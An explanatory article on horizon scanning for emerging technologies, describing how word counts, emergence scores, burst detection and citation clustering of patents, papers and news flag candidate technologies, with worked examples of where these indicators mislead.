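# Horizon scanning for emerging technologies: detection from patents, publications and news, and where the data mislead

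## What is horizon scanning, and what counts as spotting a technology early?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change so that an organisation can prepare. The change may be a new disease, a social trend, a shift in trade or a new technology. Much of the search for new technologies now involves analysing a large collection of patents, scientific papers or news articles, called a corpus, to find topics that have begun to appear more often. The result is usually a list of technologies to examine more closely.

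The European Commission's definition of horizon scanning comes from a study it paid for, *Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015), which described scanning as a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". By this definition, a scanner need only show that a development might matter, not that it will. The search can cover all fields or just one, and can look one year ahead or thirty.

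A forecast, unlike a horizon scan, commits to a claim that anyone can later check. Someone who gives a 30% chance that a commercial fusion plant will feed a power grid by 2040 has named an event, a probability and a date. Putting fusion on a list of forty technologies to watch only nominates it as a candidate. In the UK, Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) separates the two by time frame, with projections and forecasts for the short term and scanning for the period where statistical methods no longer work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), which drew on 192 scientists and technologists and looked 12 months and five years ahead, states that it is "not predictive".

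That disclaimer is fair, but a scan can still be tested. Anyone who lists twenty technologies and leaves out a thousand implies that the twenty are more likely to matter. If they turn out to matter no more often than twenty chosen at random, the list is useless.

In *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, Cuhls (2019) worried that decision-makers had come to believe in the predictive power of automated scans, although the software just extrapolates from past counts. Cuhls places scanning at the start of foresight, a longer process in which people gather intelligence, make sense of it, choose priorities and then act. A scan that stops after gathering intelligence leaves the client with findings that are vague and hard to use.

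### Who scans, and why

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a guide for policymakers, draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from single government units to international initiatives. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISI contributed to the guide, and its own *Scan of scans* covers 64 publicly available scans. That collection therefore leaves out secret scans by intelligence agencies and private ones by companies.

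Organisations scan for different reasons. Health services were early users. In 1997 a European workshop brought together 27 policy makers and researchers from 12 countries to discuss detecting and evaluating new medical technologies early, and Britain now funds a national scanning centre for health. Health planners need to know which treatments will arrive in the next few years and what they will cost. Research ministries want to know what to fund, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, mines text for them. Intelligence agencies fear surprise by a rival, so the United States paid for FUSE, a research programme to automate the search. The World Economic Forum publishes an annual list of emerging technologies for a general audience.

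The key technologies in the OECD review include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. None of these would have surprised a science journalist in 2020. The labels are also very broad, and a ministry can do little with "advanced materials" until someone narrows it to a particular material and use.

The OECD review lists AI-enabled analytics among the advances in method, and practitioners have adopted them quickly. For *AI in Strategic Foresight*, the OECD and World Economic Forum surveyed 167 people who do foresight in government, business, academia and civil society. Between 60% and 69% of them used AI to synthesise data, scan and cluster signals, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025). Almost all thought that AI supplements human insight without replacing it, and many reported saving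 time. The survey measures adoption and satisfaction, though, and faster searching does not by itself produce a better list. The review also describes interpreting early signals as a continuing difficulty, and a tool that gathers more signals adds to that work.

The boundary between horizon scanning and forecasting has become less clear as the tools have multiplied. The method in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* begins with horizon scanning, and its sources include patent analysis, generative AI and crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the probability of future events.

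### Weak signals

A weak signal is an early, incomplete sign of a possible development, visible before its importance is clear. The idea comes from the management scholar Igor Ansoff's *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), written after the oil embargo of 1973. He began by observing that most of the companies surprised by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though commentators had blamed the lack of such systems when events surprised companies in the 1950s and after.

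Ansoff's explanation was based on how much a manager knows at each stage. At first the manager senses only that some threat or opportunity exists, then learns where it comes from, and later roughly what it will do, how strongly and when. The possible responses, and a fair idea of what each would achieve, come last. Conventional planning needs the later kinds of knowledge, and by the time a firm has them it may have no time left to respond. Ansoff therefore advised firms to act in proportion to what they knew, watching more closely on a vague hint and committing substantial money only as they learned more. This approach aimed for wider awareness and did not require better prediction.

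The concept of a weak signal was loosely defined from the start, and its use spread. van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, collected 68 descriptions of a weak signal from the research literature and found that the most common one appeared only five times. They broke the descriptions into keywords, grouped these statistically and arrived at a definition in which a signal's weakness is its distance from the receiver's frame of reference. Their example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who watched a video of the iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the subscription model through which millions of people would get the phone.

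The iPhone's launch was broadcast, and the signal was strong by any count of documents. It was weak only in relation to what Ballmer knew and assumed. Software that searches a corpus for rare but growing terms instead measures how rarely a topic appears in that corpus. Every specialist may already know about a topic that rarely appears there, and the minister who will have to deal with a topic may be unaware of it even when it appears often.

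### What makes a technology "emerging"

Most scans claim to find emerging technologies, but for years writers used the word "emerging" without agreeing on what it meant. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) proposed a definition based on earlier studies. They searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 2,201 publications with the term or a close variant in the title. They narrowed these to 12 studies that defined the term or helped to define it, and drew five attributes from them. By their definition, an emerging technology is radically new, grows relatively fast, remains recognisable as a distinct technology over time, and could have a considerable impact, which is uncertain because it still lies ahead.

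| Attribute | Studies naming it (of 12) | Before emergence | During emergence | After emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | 2 | high | falling | low |
| Relatively fast growth | 3 | slow or not begun | taking off | level or declining |
| Coherence | 4 | low | rising | high |
| Prominent impact | 9 | low | rising | level or declining |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | 7 | high | falling | low |

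Rotolo and colleagues present the phases as a stylised picture and did not fit them to data. They also insist that each attribute is relative to a field. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, then was used to communicate with lighthouses, then carried voices and finally data. The underlying technology was old at each move, but it was radically new to the field it entered. Impact is also relative, so a diagnostic test that transforms the treatment of one disease qualifies on impact even if it has little effect outside that specialty.

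Growth is the easiest of the five to count in a corpus, yet only three of the 12 studies named it. Nine named impact, which cannot be counted in today's documents because it has not happened yet. A rise in documents therefore does not show that a technology will matter. For example, publications with "emerging technologies" in their titles grew by an average of 12.5% a year from 1980 to 2013, while Scopus as a whole grew by 4.9%. A scanner would have flagged the phrase, but the figures establish only that its use had grown.

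The attributes are also hard to satisfy together. A radically new technology has few documents behind it, while evidence that a topic is coherent and lasting takes years of documents to build up. Growth is also hard to detect in small topics. If papers on a topic appear independently of one another, the difference between two yearly counts, *a* and *b*, has a standard deviation of about √(*a* + *b*). A topic that goes from 3 papers to 6 has doubled, but the rise is only one standard deviation (√9 = 3), and chance alone would produce a rise at least that big about one time in five. Among 10,000 such small topics with no real growth, about 2,000 would appear to grow this much. A topic that goes from 3,000 papers to 3,900 has grown by only 30%, but the rise is nearly eleven standard deviations, too large to be chance, and people in the field already know about the topic.

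A scanner can deal with the noise by requiring three good years in a row before flagging a technology, but this can lose up to three years of warning. Better statistics can improve this tradeoff but can't remove it, because the later years' data do not exist yet.

### Papers, patents and news

Researchers gain credit, jobs and grants by publishing first, so when a technology grows out of science, papers tend to be its earliest public trace. They often date from the stage when something has worked in one laboratory under good conditions. Some technologies don't begin with new science. Rotolo and colleagues give the example of aircraft builders in the 1930s, who cut air resistance by replacing dome-headed rivets with flush ones, without any scientific breakthrough. Smartphones mostly combined parts that already existed. A search for new science would have found little in either case.

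Patent attorneys write patents for inventors and their employers, who want the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. An application shows that somebody thought an idea was worth the fees, usually before there was a product to sell. Many of these inventions never reach a market. Attorneys also have an incentive to describe an invention broadly, and no reason to use the name the public will later know it by.

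Papers, patents and news are all written for purposes other than horizon scanning. Journalists write for their readers, often starting from a company or university press release. Coverage increases when there is something to report, such as a demonstration, a large investment, a product or a scandal. News therefore usually appears later than papers and patents, although a secretive company's launch can make headlines before either.

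### Hits, misses and lead time

Three measures describe how well a scan did. In an invented example, a team publishes a list of 20 topics in 2015. By 2025, 10 technologies in the field have become important, and 5 of them were on the list.

*Precision* is the share of flagged topics that turn out to be important, here 5 of 20, or 25%. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of important topics that the team flagged, here 5 of 10, or 50%. The team raised 15 false alarms and missed 5 technologies.

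Whether 25% is good depends on which topics the team was choosing from. If it chose its 20 from 1,000 topics, a random draw of 20 would contain 0.2 winners on average, so 5 is impressive. If it chose from 40 topics that specialists already thought promising, a random draw would contain 5 on average, so the team did no better than chance.

Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. If the team had listed 100 topics and caught 9 of the 10, recall would have risen to 90% and precision would have dropped to 9%. A defence ministry worried about being surprised might accept that, if it has the staff to investigate 91 topics that turn out not to matter. Recall is harder to establish than precision because it requires a complete list of what mattered, including things that no scanner thought of. Somebody has to draw up that list afterwards, and the result depends heavily on who does it and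 how generous they are in deciding what mattered.

*Lead time* is the interval between the scan flagging a technology and its importance becoming widely known. Suppose the 5 successes gained wide recognition 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 years after the list appeared. The average lead time is three years, but most of that comes from a single technology, and the median is two. For one of the five, the scan gave no advance warning. Precision doesn't reflect these differences, and a team can always raise it by listing technologies that are already well known.

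Lead time also has to be measured from a reference event. Suppose one of the five technologies had its first paper in 2006, its first product in 2013 and its first wave of press coverage in 2017. The 2015 list came two years before the press coverage, two years after the product and nine years after the paper. A team that picks the event after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes its scan look good.

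Each choice has its faults. The first product is easy to date, but it often fails and is forgotten. Press coverage is closer to what people mean by "generally known", but it rises as readily for hype as for substance. Widespread use comes closest to showing that a technology matters, but it can take decades, and few funders will wait that long to find out whether their scan worked. Researchers who test scanning methods therefore often check instead whether the number of documents on the topic kept increasing. These counts are easy to get and sit in the same database as the original signal. By this standard, however, a technology counts as a success if thousands of people wrote about it, even if nobody used it.

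## How do word counts produce a list of emerging technologies?

The simplest way to search millions of documents for new technologies is to count words. Software records how many documents use each term each year, then uses the counts to compute an emergence indicator, a number meant to rank topics by how strongly they are emerging. Analysts read the top of the ranking and discard whatever makes no sense. The choice of indicator determines which kinds of growth and noise appear in the ranking.

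### The Joint Research Centre's method

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published lists of weak signals made this way since 2019. In *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, which presents the first list, Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2019) began by building a dictionary. They used software to extract the words, phrases and acronyms from the titles, abstracts and author keywords of 2.15 million Scopus papers from 2014 to 2018. They chose only recent papers to capture current vocabulary.

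They used TF-IDF, a standard weighting, to pick out the informative terms. It usually multiplies the number of times a term appears in a document by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the term. Among 2.15 million papers, the logarithm is 0.7 for a word found in half of them and 10 for a term found in 100, so each use of the rarer term counts about 14 times as much. The software also reduced words to their stems, so that "battery" and "batteries" became one entry. The final dictionary had more than four million "concepts", but a concept here is any term that got through these steps, and few of them can have been technologies.

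The team then ran one search per concept over papers from 1996 to 2018. For each of the resulting sets of papers the software calculated a ratio that the Joint Research Centre calls activeness:

activeness = papers on the concept from 2016 to 2018 ÷ papers on the concept from 1996 to 2018

A concept with 400 papers, 300 of them from the last three years, has an activeness of 75%. The team calculated this ratio for several recent periods and treated the concepts with the highest values as raw weak signals.

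Many of these were junk, so the team filtered them. They dropped every set that fell below a minimum number of papers. They then measured "semantic compactness", which is high when the papers in a set are about similar things. The software turns each paper into a list of numbers, one for each concept, and compares two papers by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos θ = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

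The result runs from 0 for papers with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Two invented battery papers with weights of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) for "zinc", "electrolyte" and the name of a conference have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. Two papers that share only the conference name, with weights of (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), have a cosine of 0.1. A conference first held in 2016 has an activeness of 100%, so activeness alone would not exclude its name. The filter may also reject a general-purpose technique that spreads into medicine, finance and farming at once, because the papers that mention it have little in common too.

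People removed typos by hand. These are more likely to score well because the dictionary comes from recent papers, and a typo that appears in a handful of them has no older papers to lower its activeness.

Finally, the analysts rebuilt each remaining signal in TIM Technology, the Joint Research Centre's monitoring system, which holds patents and EU research grants as well as papers. They rewrote each search to catch documents the original term had missed, then checked whether the signal still held up. They finished with 256 signals, about one for every 16,000 concepts in the dictionary.

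The team also calculated figures for each signal, including the share of its documents that were patents. Patents made up more than half the documents on the "Internet of Vehicles", or cars that exchange data with one another and with the road. Its activeness was modest because the number of documents had been growing for several years. Eulaerts and colleagues took this combination to mean the technology might soon become commercial.

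*Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) used much the same steps for the 2024 list, with a dictionary drawn from about 11 million papers, and also searched patents for signals. The team ran the software on chosen subjects such as energy, quantum computing and food, and reported 221 signals. In between, the 2020 list had 75 signals plus four clusters (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*), and the 2021 list had 93 signals (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2022, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*). These totals don't measure how fast technology was moving, partly because they depend on how signals were grouped. The 2020 team found many signals related to blockchain, RNA, neural networks and the virus that causes COVID-19, and grouped them into the four clusters.

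### Why old technologies score well

A topic can have a fairly high activeness without growing faster than science as a whole. If it had the same number of papers every year from 1996 to 2018, 13% of them would be from the last three years. But scientists publish more each year, and a topic that kept pace with the 4.9% annual growth that Rotolo and colleagues reported for Scopus would have an activeness of about 20%.

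The ratio also doesn't reflect a topic's size or whether it is growing or shrinking. A topic with 70 papers in 2016, 20 in 2017, 10 in 2018 and none before has an activeness of 100%, although researchers are abandoning it. For the 2019 list, Eulaerts and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying three activeness percentages for different periods and dividing by 10,000. If the periods are the last year, the last two years and the last three, the declining topic scores 10 × 30 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 3, while a topic with the same counts in reverse order scores 70 × 90 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 63.

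Multiplying doesn't keep old technologies off the list. The 2019 list includes long short-term memory networks, which are neural networks with memory cells that can hold on to information over a long sequence, such as a spoken sentence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced them in 1997, and Google moved its translation service to them in 2016. They could reach the list because their use rose steeply in the 2010s. If researchers had written 2,000 papers on them up to 2015 and 8,000 from 2016 to 2018 (invented figures), then 21 years after their introduction their activeness would have been 80%.

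Renaming has a similar effect. Suppose engineers publish 40 papers a year on a device from 1996 to 2015, 800 in all. In 2016 they adopt a new name for it, and publish 50, 100 and 150 papers in the next three years. A search for the new name finds 300 papers, all recent, so the activeness is 100%. A search for both names finds 1,100 papers, and the activeness falls to 27%, not much above the 20% of a topic that keeps pace.

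The analysts are supposed to catch such cases when they rebuild the signals, and Eulaerts and colleagues describe an old technology with a new name as a typical false positive. Some old technologies stay on the list anyway. Reconfigurable intelligent surfaces are panels that steer radio waves by adjusting how they reflect them. In the 2024 report they had an activeness of 95%, meaning that only 5% of their documents dated from before 2021, although the documents went back more than two decades. According to the report, research progressed slowly until it reached a tipping point. That may be right, but a few early documents on loosely related panels would produce the same numbers.

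Whether these are mistakes depends on what the list is for. Eulaerts and colleagues wanted to find new uses of existing technologies as well as new technologies, and a ministry may need to know that an old technique has suddenly become useful. The 2019 report describes aluminium-air batteries as an old concept that had recently attracted attention, and the 2020 report describes deepfakes similarly. However, both reports are subtitled "Technologies at a very early stage of development", and long short-term memory networks were not at that stage in 2019.

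### Scoring the terms within one field

The Joint Research Centre searches across science, but a research manager more often needs to know what is new within a single field, and may have only a few thousand abstracts to work with. Porter, Garner and colleagues designed a score for this situation in *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*. They had taken part in FUSE, the US intelligence research programme, whose teams could use full texts and entire databases, and they wanted a score that an analyst could calculate on a desktop computer.

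An analyst first collects the records on a field over ten years. Porter and colleagues call the first three years the base period and the other seven the active period. Software extracts phrases from the titles and abstracts, and a term goes forward only if it passes five thresholds:

- It appears in at least three different years.
- It appears in at least seven records.
- Its number of records at least doubles from the base period to the active period.
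- It appears in fewer than 15% of the base period's records.
- More than one author uses it, and these authors don't all share the same set of records.

A term can meet the doubling requirement without growing, because the active period is more than twice as long as the base period. For example, a term that appears in one record every year has three records in the base period and seven in the active period.

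Measuring growth is therefore up to the score itself. Call the number of records that contain the term in each active year c₁ to c₇, and the total number of records in those years N₁ to N₇. The score has three components:

active period trend = (c₅ + c₆ + c₇) ÷ (√N₅ + √N₆ + √N₇) − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ (√N₁ + √N₂ + √N₃)

recent trend = 10 × [(c₆ + c₇) ÷ (√N₆ + √N₇) − (c₄ + c₅) ÷ (√N₄ + √N₅)]

slope = 10 × (c₇ ÷ √N₇ − c₄ ÷ √N₄) ÷ 3

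**score = 2 × active period trend + recent trend + slope**

(The published formula divides only c₄ ÷ √N₄ by 3, the number of years between the two points. A slope only makes sense if the 3 divides the whole difference.)

In an invented field with 100 records a year, a term appears in 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 records in successive years. The square root of 100 is 10, so the active period trend is 40/30 − 6/30 = 1.13, the recent trend is 10 × (32/20 − 13/20) = 9.5, and the slope is 10 × (2.0 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 5. The score counts the active period trend twice, so it is 2 × 1.13 + 9.5 + 5 = 16.8.

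Now suppose the analyst runs the scan early, when the database has indexed only 50 of the last year's 100 records, and 10 of those 50 contain the term. The term's share is still 20%, but its score drops by a third.

| Component | Last year complete | Last year half indexed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × active period trend | 2.27 | 1.82 |
| Recent trend | 9.50 | 6.39 |
| Slope | 5.00 | 3.05 |
| Score | 16.8 | 11.3 |

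The square roots cause the drop, because dividing a count by √N is the same as multiplying the term's share of the records by √N. A year with half the records therefore contributes less even when the share is unchanged. Porter and colleagues warn about incomplete final years, and suggest deleting the last year, merging it with the one before, or adjusting for the missing records. Adjusting keeps the scan current but requires knowing how much is missing.

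The square roots also raise the score of a term in a growing field. Suppose the field has 100, 120, 160, 200, 260, 320 and 400 records in successive years. A term that appears in exactly 5% of them every year still scores about 3.6.

That exceeds 1.77, the cut-off Porter and colleagues set for counting a term as emerging. After comparing the terms that different cut-offs would let through, they wanted a number between 1.5 and 2. They chose the square root of pi, though they admit that the link to pi is incidental. Few terms pass both the thresholds and the cut-off. Of 10,768 terms in a set of papers on non-linear programming, a branch of applied mathematics, 29 reached 1.77. In larger sets, 36 of 26,093 terms on big data did so, as did 81 of 29,121 on dye-sensitised solar cells, which use a dye to capture light.

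A selective score can still be noisy, because most of its weight falls on the final year, where each extra record adds 9 ÷ √N. In a field with 100 records a year, a term that appears in five records every year scores zero. If it appears in seven in the last year, it scores 1.8 and passes. A term that averages five records a year will reach seven or more by chance in about one year in four. The non-linear programming set had roughly 250 records a year, so four extra records in the last year would make a flat term pass. The ten highest-scoring terms in that set included "novel approach" and "model results".

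The data set on big data was larger and its top ten made more sense, but an analyst would already have known much of it. The highest score by far, 46.7, went to "big data", the subject of the search. The top ten also included "big data analytics", "Big Data process", and two entries each for MapReduce and Hadoop, both well-known tools for processing large data sets. High-scoring terms did tend to stay common over the following three years.

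The method detects new concepts slowly. In *An indicator of technical emergence*, Carley, Newman and colleagues (2018) describe the same score and concede that it is not suited to spotting a concept within months of its introduction, which a panel of experts might manage. They accept the delay because they want evidence that a community has formed around a term. They ran the method on dye-sensitized solar cells, a field that began to grow after a 1991 paper. The first ten-year window, which ended in 2000, contained 13 emergent terms, and the window from 2001 to 2010 contained 107. An analyst who waited for a full window would have got the first result nine years after the founding paper.

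### Finding when a rise began

Activeness and the emergence score both need somebody to fix the periods in advance, and neither gives a date for when a rise began. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg took a different approach in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002). In the version that suits yearly counts, a term is always in one of two states. In the normal state, documents use it at its average rate over the whole period, p₀. In the burst state they use it at a higher rate, p₁, which the analyst often sets at twice p₀. For a year with *d* documents, *r* of which use the term, each state has a cost that shows how badly it fits the count:

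cost = −ln [C(d, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(d − r)]

Here *p* is the rate in that state and C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose *r* documents from *d*. The expression in brackets is the probability that exactly *r* of the *d* documents use the term if each does so with probability *p*, so the cost is low when the state makes the observed count likely. Entering the burst state adds a cost of γ × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of years and γ is a setting, usually 1. Leaving it adds nothing. An algorithm then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. The extra cost stops the algorithm from marking a burst each time the count rises slightly, and a higher γ leaves only the stronger bursts.

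In the invented field with 100 records a year, the term appears in 51 of 700 records, so p₀ is 7.3% and p₁ is 14.6%. The burst state fits better in any year with 11 or more uses, and only the last two years, with 12 and 20, reach that level. It improves the fit by 1.1 in the sixth year and 7.3 in the seventh, or 8.4 in total. This is well above the penalty of ln 7, or 1.9, for entering the burst state, so the algorithm dates the start of the burst to the sixth year. If the database has indexed only half of the last year's records, the total improvement falls to 6.3, and the burst still starts in the sixth year.

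The method can find a sudden change in an old and large topic, which activeness misses. Suppose a topic has 1,000 papers a year for 22 years and 2,000 in the 23rd, in a database that adds a million papers a year. Its activeness over the last three years is 17%, not far above the 13% of a topic with constant output. The burst state improves the fit score for the final year by more than 300, while the penalty for entering that state is about 3. The method can also find a topic that surged ten years ago and then faded, which helps in checking how past excitement turned out.

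But the dates can be misleadingly precise. The term in the invented field grew by half or more every year, and the sixth year stood out only because the count went above 10.6.

### Separating rare terms from common ones

Activeness gives the same 100% to a topic with 20 recent papers and to one with 20,000, while a scanner looking for weak signals cares only about the small one. Janghyeok Yoon's *Detecting weak signals for long-term business opportunities using text mining of Web news* (2012) keeps growth and frequency apart. Griol-Barres, Milla and Millet, in *System Implementation for the Detection of Weak Signals of the Future*, give the two measures as follows, for year *j* out of *n*:

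degree of visibility = (TF ÷ N) × [1 − 0.05 × (n − j)]

degree of diffusion = (DF ÷ N) × [1 − 0.05 × (n − j)]

TF is the number of times the word appears in that year's documents, DF is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the number of documents in the year. The bracket takes 5% off for each year before the latest one, a rate that a group of experts chose. Visibility and diffusion differ when a few documents repeat a word. If a word appears 30 times in 100 articles, its visibility before the discount is 0.30. Its diffusion is also 0.30 if it appears once in each of 30 articles, but only 0.02 if two long articles contain all 30 uses.

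Yoon then plots each word on two maps, one for visibility and one for diffusion. Each map shows how common the word is on one axis and how fast its use is growing on the other. A common word that is growing fast is a strong signal, which people in the business probably know about. A word that is rare but growing fast on both maps is a candidate weak signal.

Growth here is a geometric mean, the constant yearly rate that would lead from the first value to the last. In the invented field, diffusion goes from 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 in the first year to 0.20 in the seventh, or 75% a year. An incomplete last year doesn't distort this rate, because 10 records out of 50 give the same 0.20. The rate is sensitive to the first year, since the years in between cancel out. If the term had appeared in two records that year instead of one, its growth would have been 56%. If it had appeared in none, it would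 have had no growth rate. The 5% discount adds about 6% a year to a word whose use is flat, but it doesn't change the ranking because it multiplies every word's yearly growth factor by the same amount.

Griol-Barres and colleagues applied these measures to 43,896 scientific papers, 1,843 New York Times articles and 48,913 tweets about artificial intelligence, and ran a similar analysis for solar panels. They added a third measure based on the standing of the journals in which a word appears. The system produced 92 candidate words for artificial intelligence, including "animal", "bottom", "making", "well" and "yield", and 134 for solar panels, including "acceptable", "wheel" and "Ahmed". Looking at the words on either side of each candidate gave more readable phrases, such as "artificial brain" and "clinical clustering", but neither identifies a particular technology. Griol-Barres and colleagues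 call the results promising, but they did not test them against later events. They point out that Yoon had checked his results against the same documents that produced them.

### When one technology has several names

All of these indicators count names, so results depend on which names the software or the analyst merges. Merging can be a big part of the work. Porter and colleagues began with 197,960 phrases from the big data abstracts. Deleting those that appeared only once left 31,348. Thesauri and fuzzy matching, which merges terms with nearly the same spelling, then reduced these to 22,474. Even then, some variants of "big data" passed the cut-off and others did not, depending on details of the cleaning. Porter and colleagues call their sets of emergent terms "somewhat fragile".

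With the yearly totals fixed, the emergence score is a sum of the term's counts, each multiplied by a constant. So if a term with a score of 3 has two spellings, and half the records use each one and none uses both, each spelling scores 1.5. Both fall below 1.77, and the technology disappears from the list.

Renaming does the opposite. Suppose that 20 of a field's 100 records each year concern the same device, and that over the last four years authors switch to a new name for it:

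| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old name | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −18 |
| New name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| Both names | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The new name scores higher than the term in the earlier example, which really was growing. Software that matches spellings can't fix this, because the two names may have no letters in common, so somebody has to know that they mean the same thing.

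The Joint Research Centre's analysts supply some of that knowledge when they rewrite the searches. For the 2021 list, the search for the antiviral drug molnupiravir also covered its code names, EIDD-2801 and MK-4482. In other cases, the analysts kept near-synonyms separate. The 2024 list has separate entries for "parameterized quantum circuits", "variational quantum circuits" and "quantum variational algorithms", although researchers often use the first two names interchangeably. Sustainable aviation fuel appears under both aerospace and energy.

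Merging phrases too freely also causes problems. Porter and colleagues' software adds the uses of a long phrase to the count of any shorter phrase inside it. In the solar cell set, "power conversion" ranked first with 179 records and "power conversion efficiency" ranked second with 174. The two phrases almost certainly refer to the same thing, a standard measure of how well a solar cell works, which is hardly new.

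Porter and colleagues respond by relying less on individual terms and more on totals for authors, organisations and countries. To get an author's total, they take the square root of each emergent term's score, multiply it by the number of the author's records that use the term, and add up the results. In an example from Carley and colleagues, an author has four papers. One uses a term with a score of 4, two use a term with a score of 3, and all four use a term with a score of 2, so the author's total is about 2 + 3.5 + 5.6 = 11.1. Such a total should change less when one variant drops off the list. It shows who is working on the fashionable topics in a field, but not whether those topics are new.

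Carley and colleagues expect the score to work well in fields with precise terminology and less well where authors use the same word for different things. It suits drugs, since each has an official name and a few code names that an analyst can look up. It is poorly suited to phrases such as "Industry 5.0", which is on the 2024 list. The main text of that report describes Industry 5.0 as a way of organising manufacturing around people rather than a technology as such. The annex, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of highly cited papers, describes it as an advanced technology that uses bioengineering and artificial intelligence.

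## How can a scan find a technology that has no settled name yet?

Counting how often a term appears can miss a technology that goes by several names if nobody has grouped them, and there is no term to count when authors describe a new device without naming it.

A scan can follow citations instead of searching for a name. Eugene Garfield, who later founded the first large citation database, illustrated the problem in 1955 with Hans Selye's 1946 paper on general adaptation syndrome, the body's response to prolonged stress. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, recount that the idea had no subject heading for the first few years after the paper came out. Garfield found 23 later articles in the same journal that cited Selye, which indexers had not filed under one heading. Anyone who followed the citations would have found them all.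 CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about today's keyword searches, which take time to build and go out of date.

### Linking papers through their references

Analysts link papers by citation in three common ways. Direct citation links two papers if one cites the other. Co-citation links two papers if a third paper cites both. Bibliographic coupling links two papers if they share a reference.

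Suppose five papers describe a soft, stretchable pressure sensor. Papers A and B date from 2015 and cite none of the others. Paper C, from 2018, cites A and B. Papers D and E came out last month, and both cite B and C. Paper D calls the device a "touch skin" and Paper E calls it a "pressure film", so a word count puts the two papers under separate topics.

| Method | Links among the five papers | Papers left out |
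|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D, B–E, C–E | none |
| Co-citation | A–B (cited together once), B–C (twice) | D, E |
| Bibliographic coupling | D–E (two shared references), C–D and C–E (one each) | A, B |

A scanner cares most about papers D and E, which nobody has cited yet. Co-citation leaves them out. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (Xie and Waltman, 2023) notes this limitation for recent papers in general. Bibliographic coupling links D to E on the day they appear, and this is the strongest link it finds. Direct citation includes them but connects them only through B and C. An analyst who prefers co-citation can cluster the older papers first, then assign each new paper to a cluster based on what it cites.

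All three methods still depend on authors knowing the same earlier work. If materials scientists wrote D and roboticists wrote E, and neither group read the other's journals, the link between the papers could disappear. Citations may also come decades late. *Identification of Emerging Scientific Topics in Bibliometric Databases* uses Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on inheritance in peas, which scientists largely ignored until 1900, to argue for indicators that don't rely on citations.

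Co-citation became the standard method partly because computing power was limited. In 1974 Henry Small and Belver Griffith could cluster only 1,832 highly cited papers, and got 115 clusters from all of science. By 2012 Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck could cluster 10 million papers by direct citation. To find the most accurate method, Klavans and Boyack took papers with at least 100 references and measured how well each method grouped those references into a few clusters. Direct citation did best. Nearly half of these papers were reviews, which researchers write once a subject has a literature to review, so the test mainly covers established subjects.

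### Seventy-one emerging topics

*Validating emerging topics in science and technology* (Small, Boyack and Klavans, 2013) describes a search of the whole Scopus database that combined two of these methods. Small, Boyack and Klavans published the search in full the next year. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran FUSE, paid for the work.

The team clustered about 18 million documents from 1996 to 2010 in two ways. Direct citation produced more than 84,000 clusters. Most lasted all 15 years, so the appearance of a new one strongly suggested something new. Co-citation produced separate clusters for each year, which the team joined into "threads" if clusters from neighbouring years shared references. Most threads were short, and many began or ended each year.

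The team then scored each direct-citation cluster for each year by counting how many of its papers were also in co-citation threads that had just begun. In the team's example, 58 of a cluster's 64 papers were in new threads. The team subtracted 3, probably the cluster's count for the previous year, and got an "emergence potential" of 55. The 58 measures novelty, and the subtraction accounts for growth. Because the score is a difference between counts, a cluster of 12 papers can't score above 12, however new they are, so the smallest and earliest topics stood little chance of ranking near the top of 84,000.

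Small and colleagues took the 25 highest-scoring clusters for each year from 2007 to 2010. Some appeared in more than one year, which left 71 topics with 31,843 papers. The team read papers from each cluster and wrote its label, so a topic did not need an agreed name to be on the list. About 40% of the topics were in medicine and the life sciences, 34% in engineering and computing, and 26% in the physical sciences. They included iron-based superconductors, swine flu, graphene oxide nanosheets, a new theory of quantum gravity, social tagging and cloud computing. The team attributed about 60% of the topics to a scientific discovery and 40% to new uses of existing knowledge. In more than half of the cases, an outside event, such as a government decision or a software release, had also played a part.

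One of the 20 topics the team presented was the safety of terpene alcohols as fragrance ingredients. The team traced its emergence to a single journal issue. Dozens of related papers published together look much like the start of a field, because they are all new and cite similar work.

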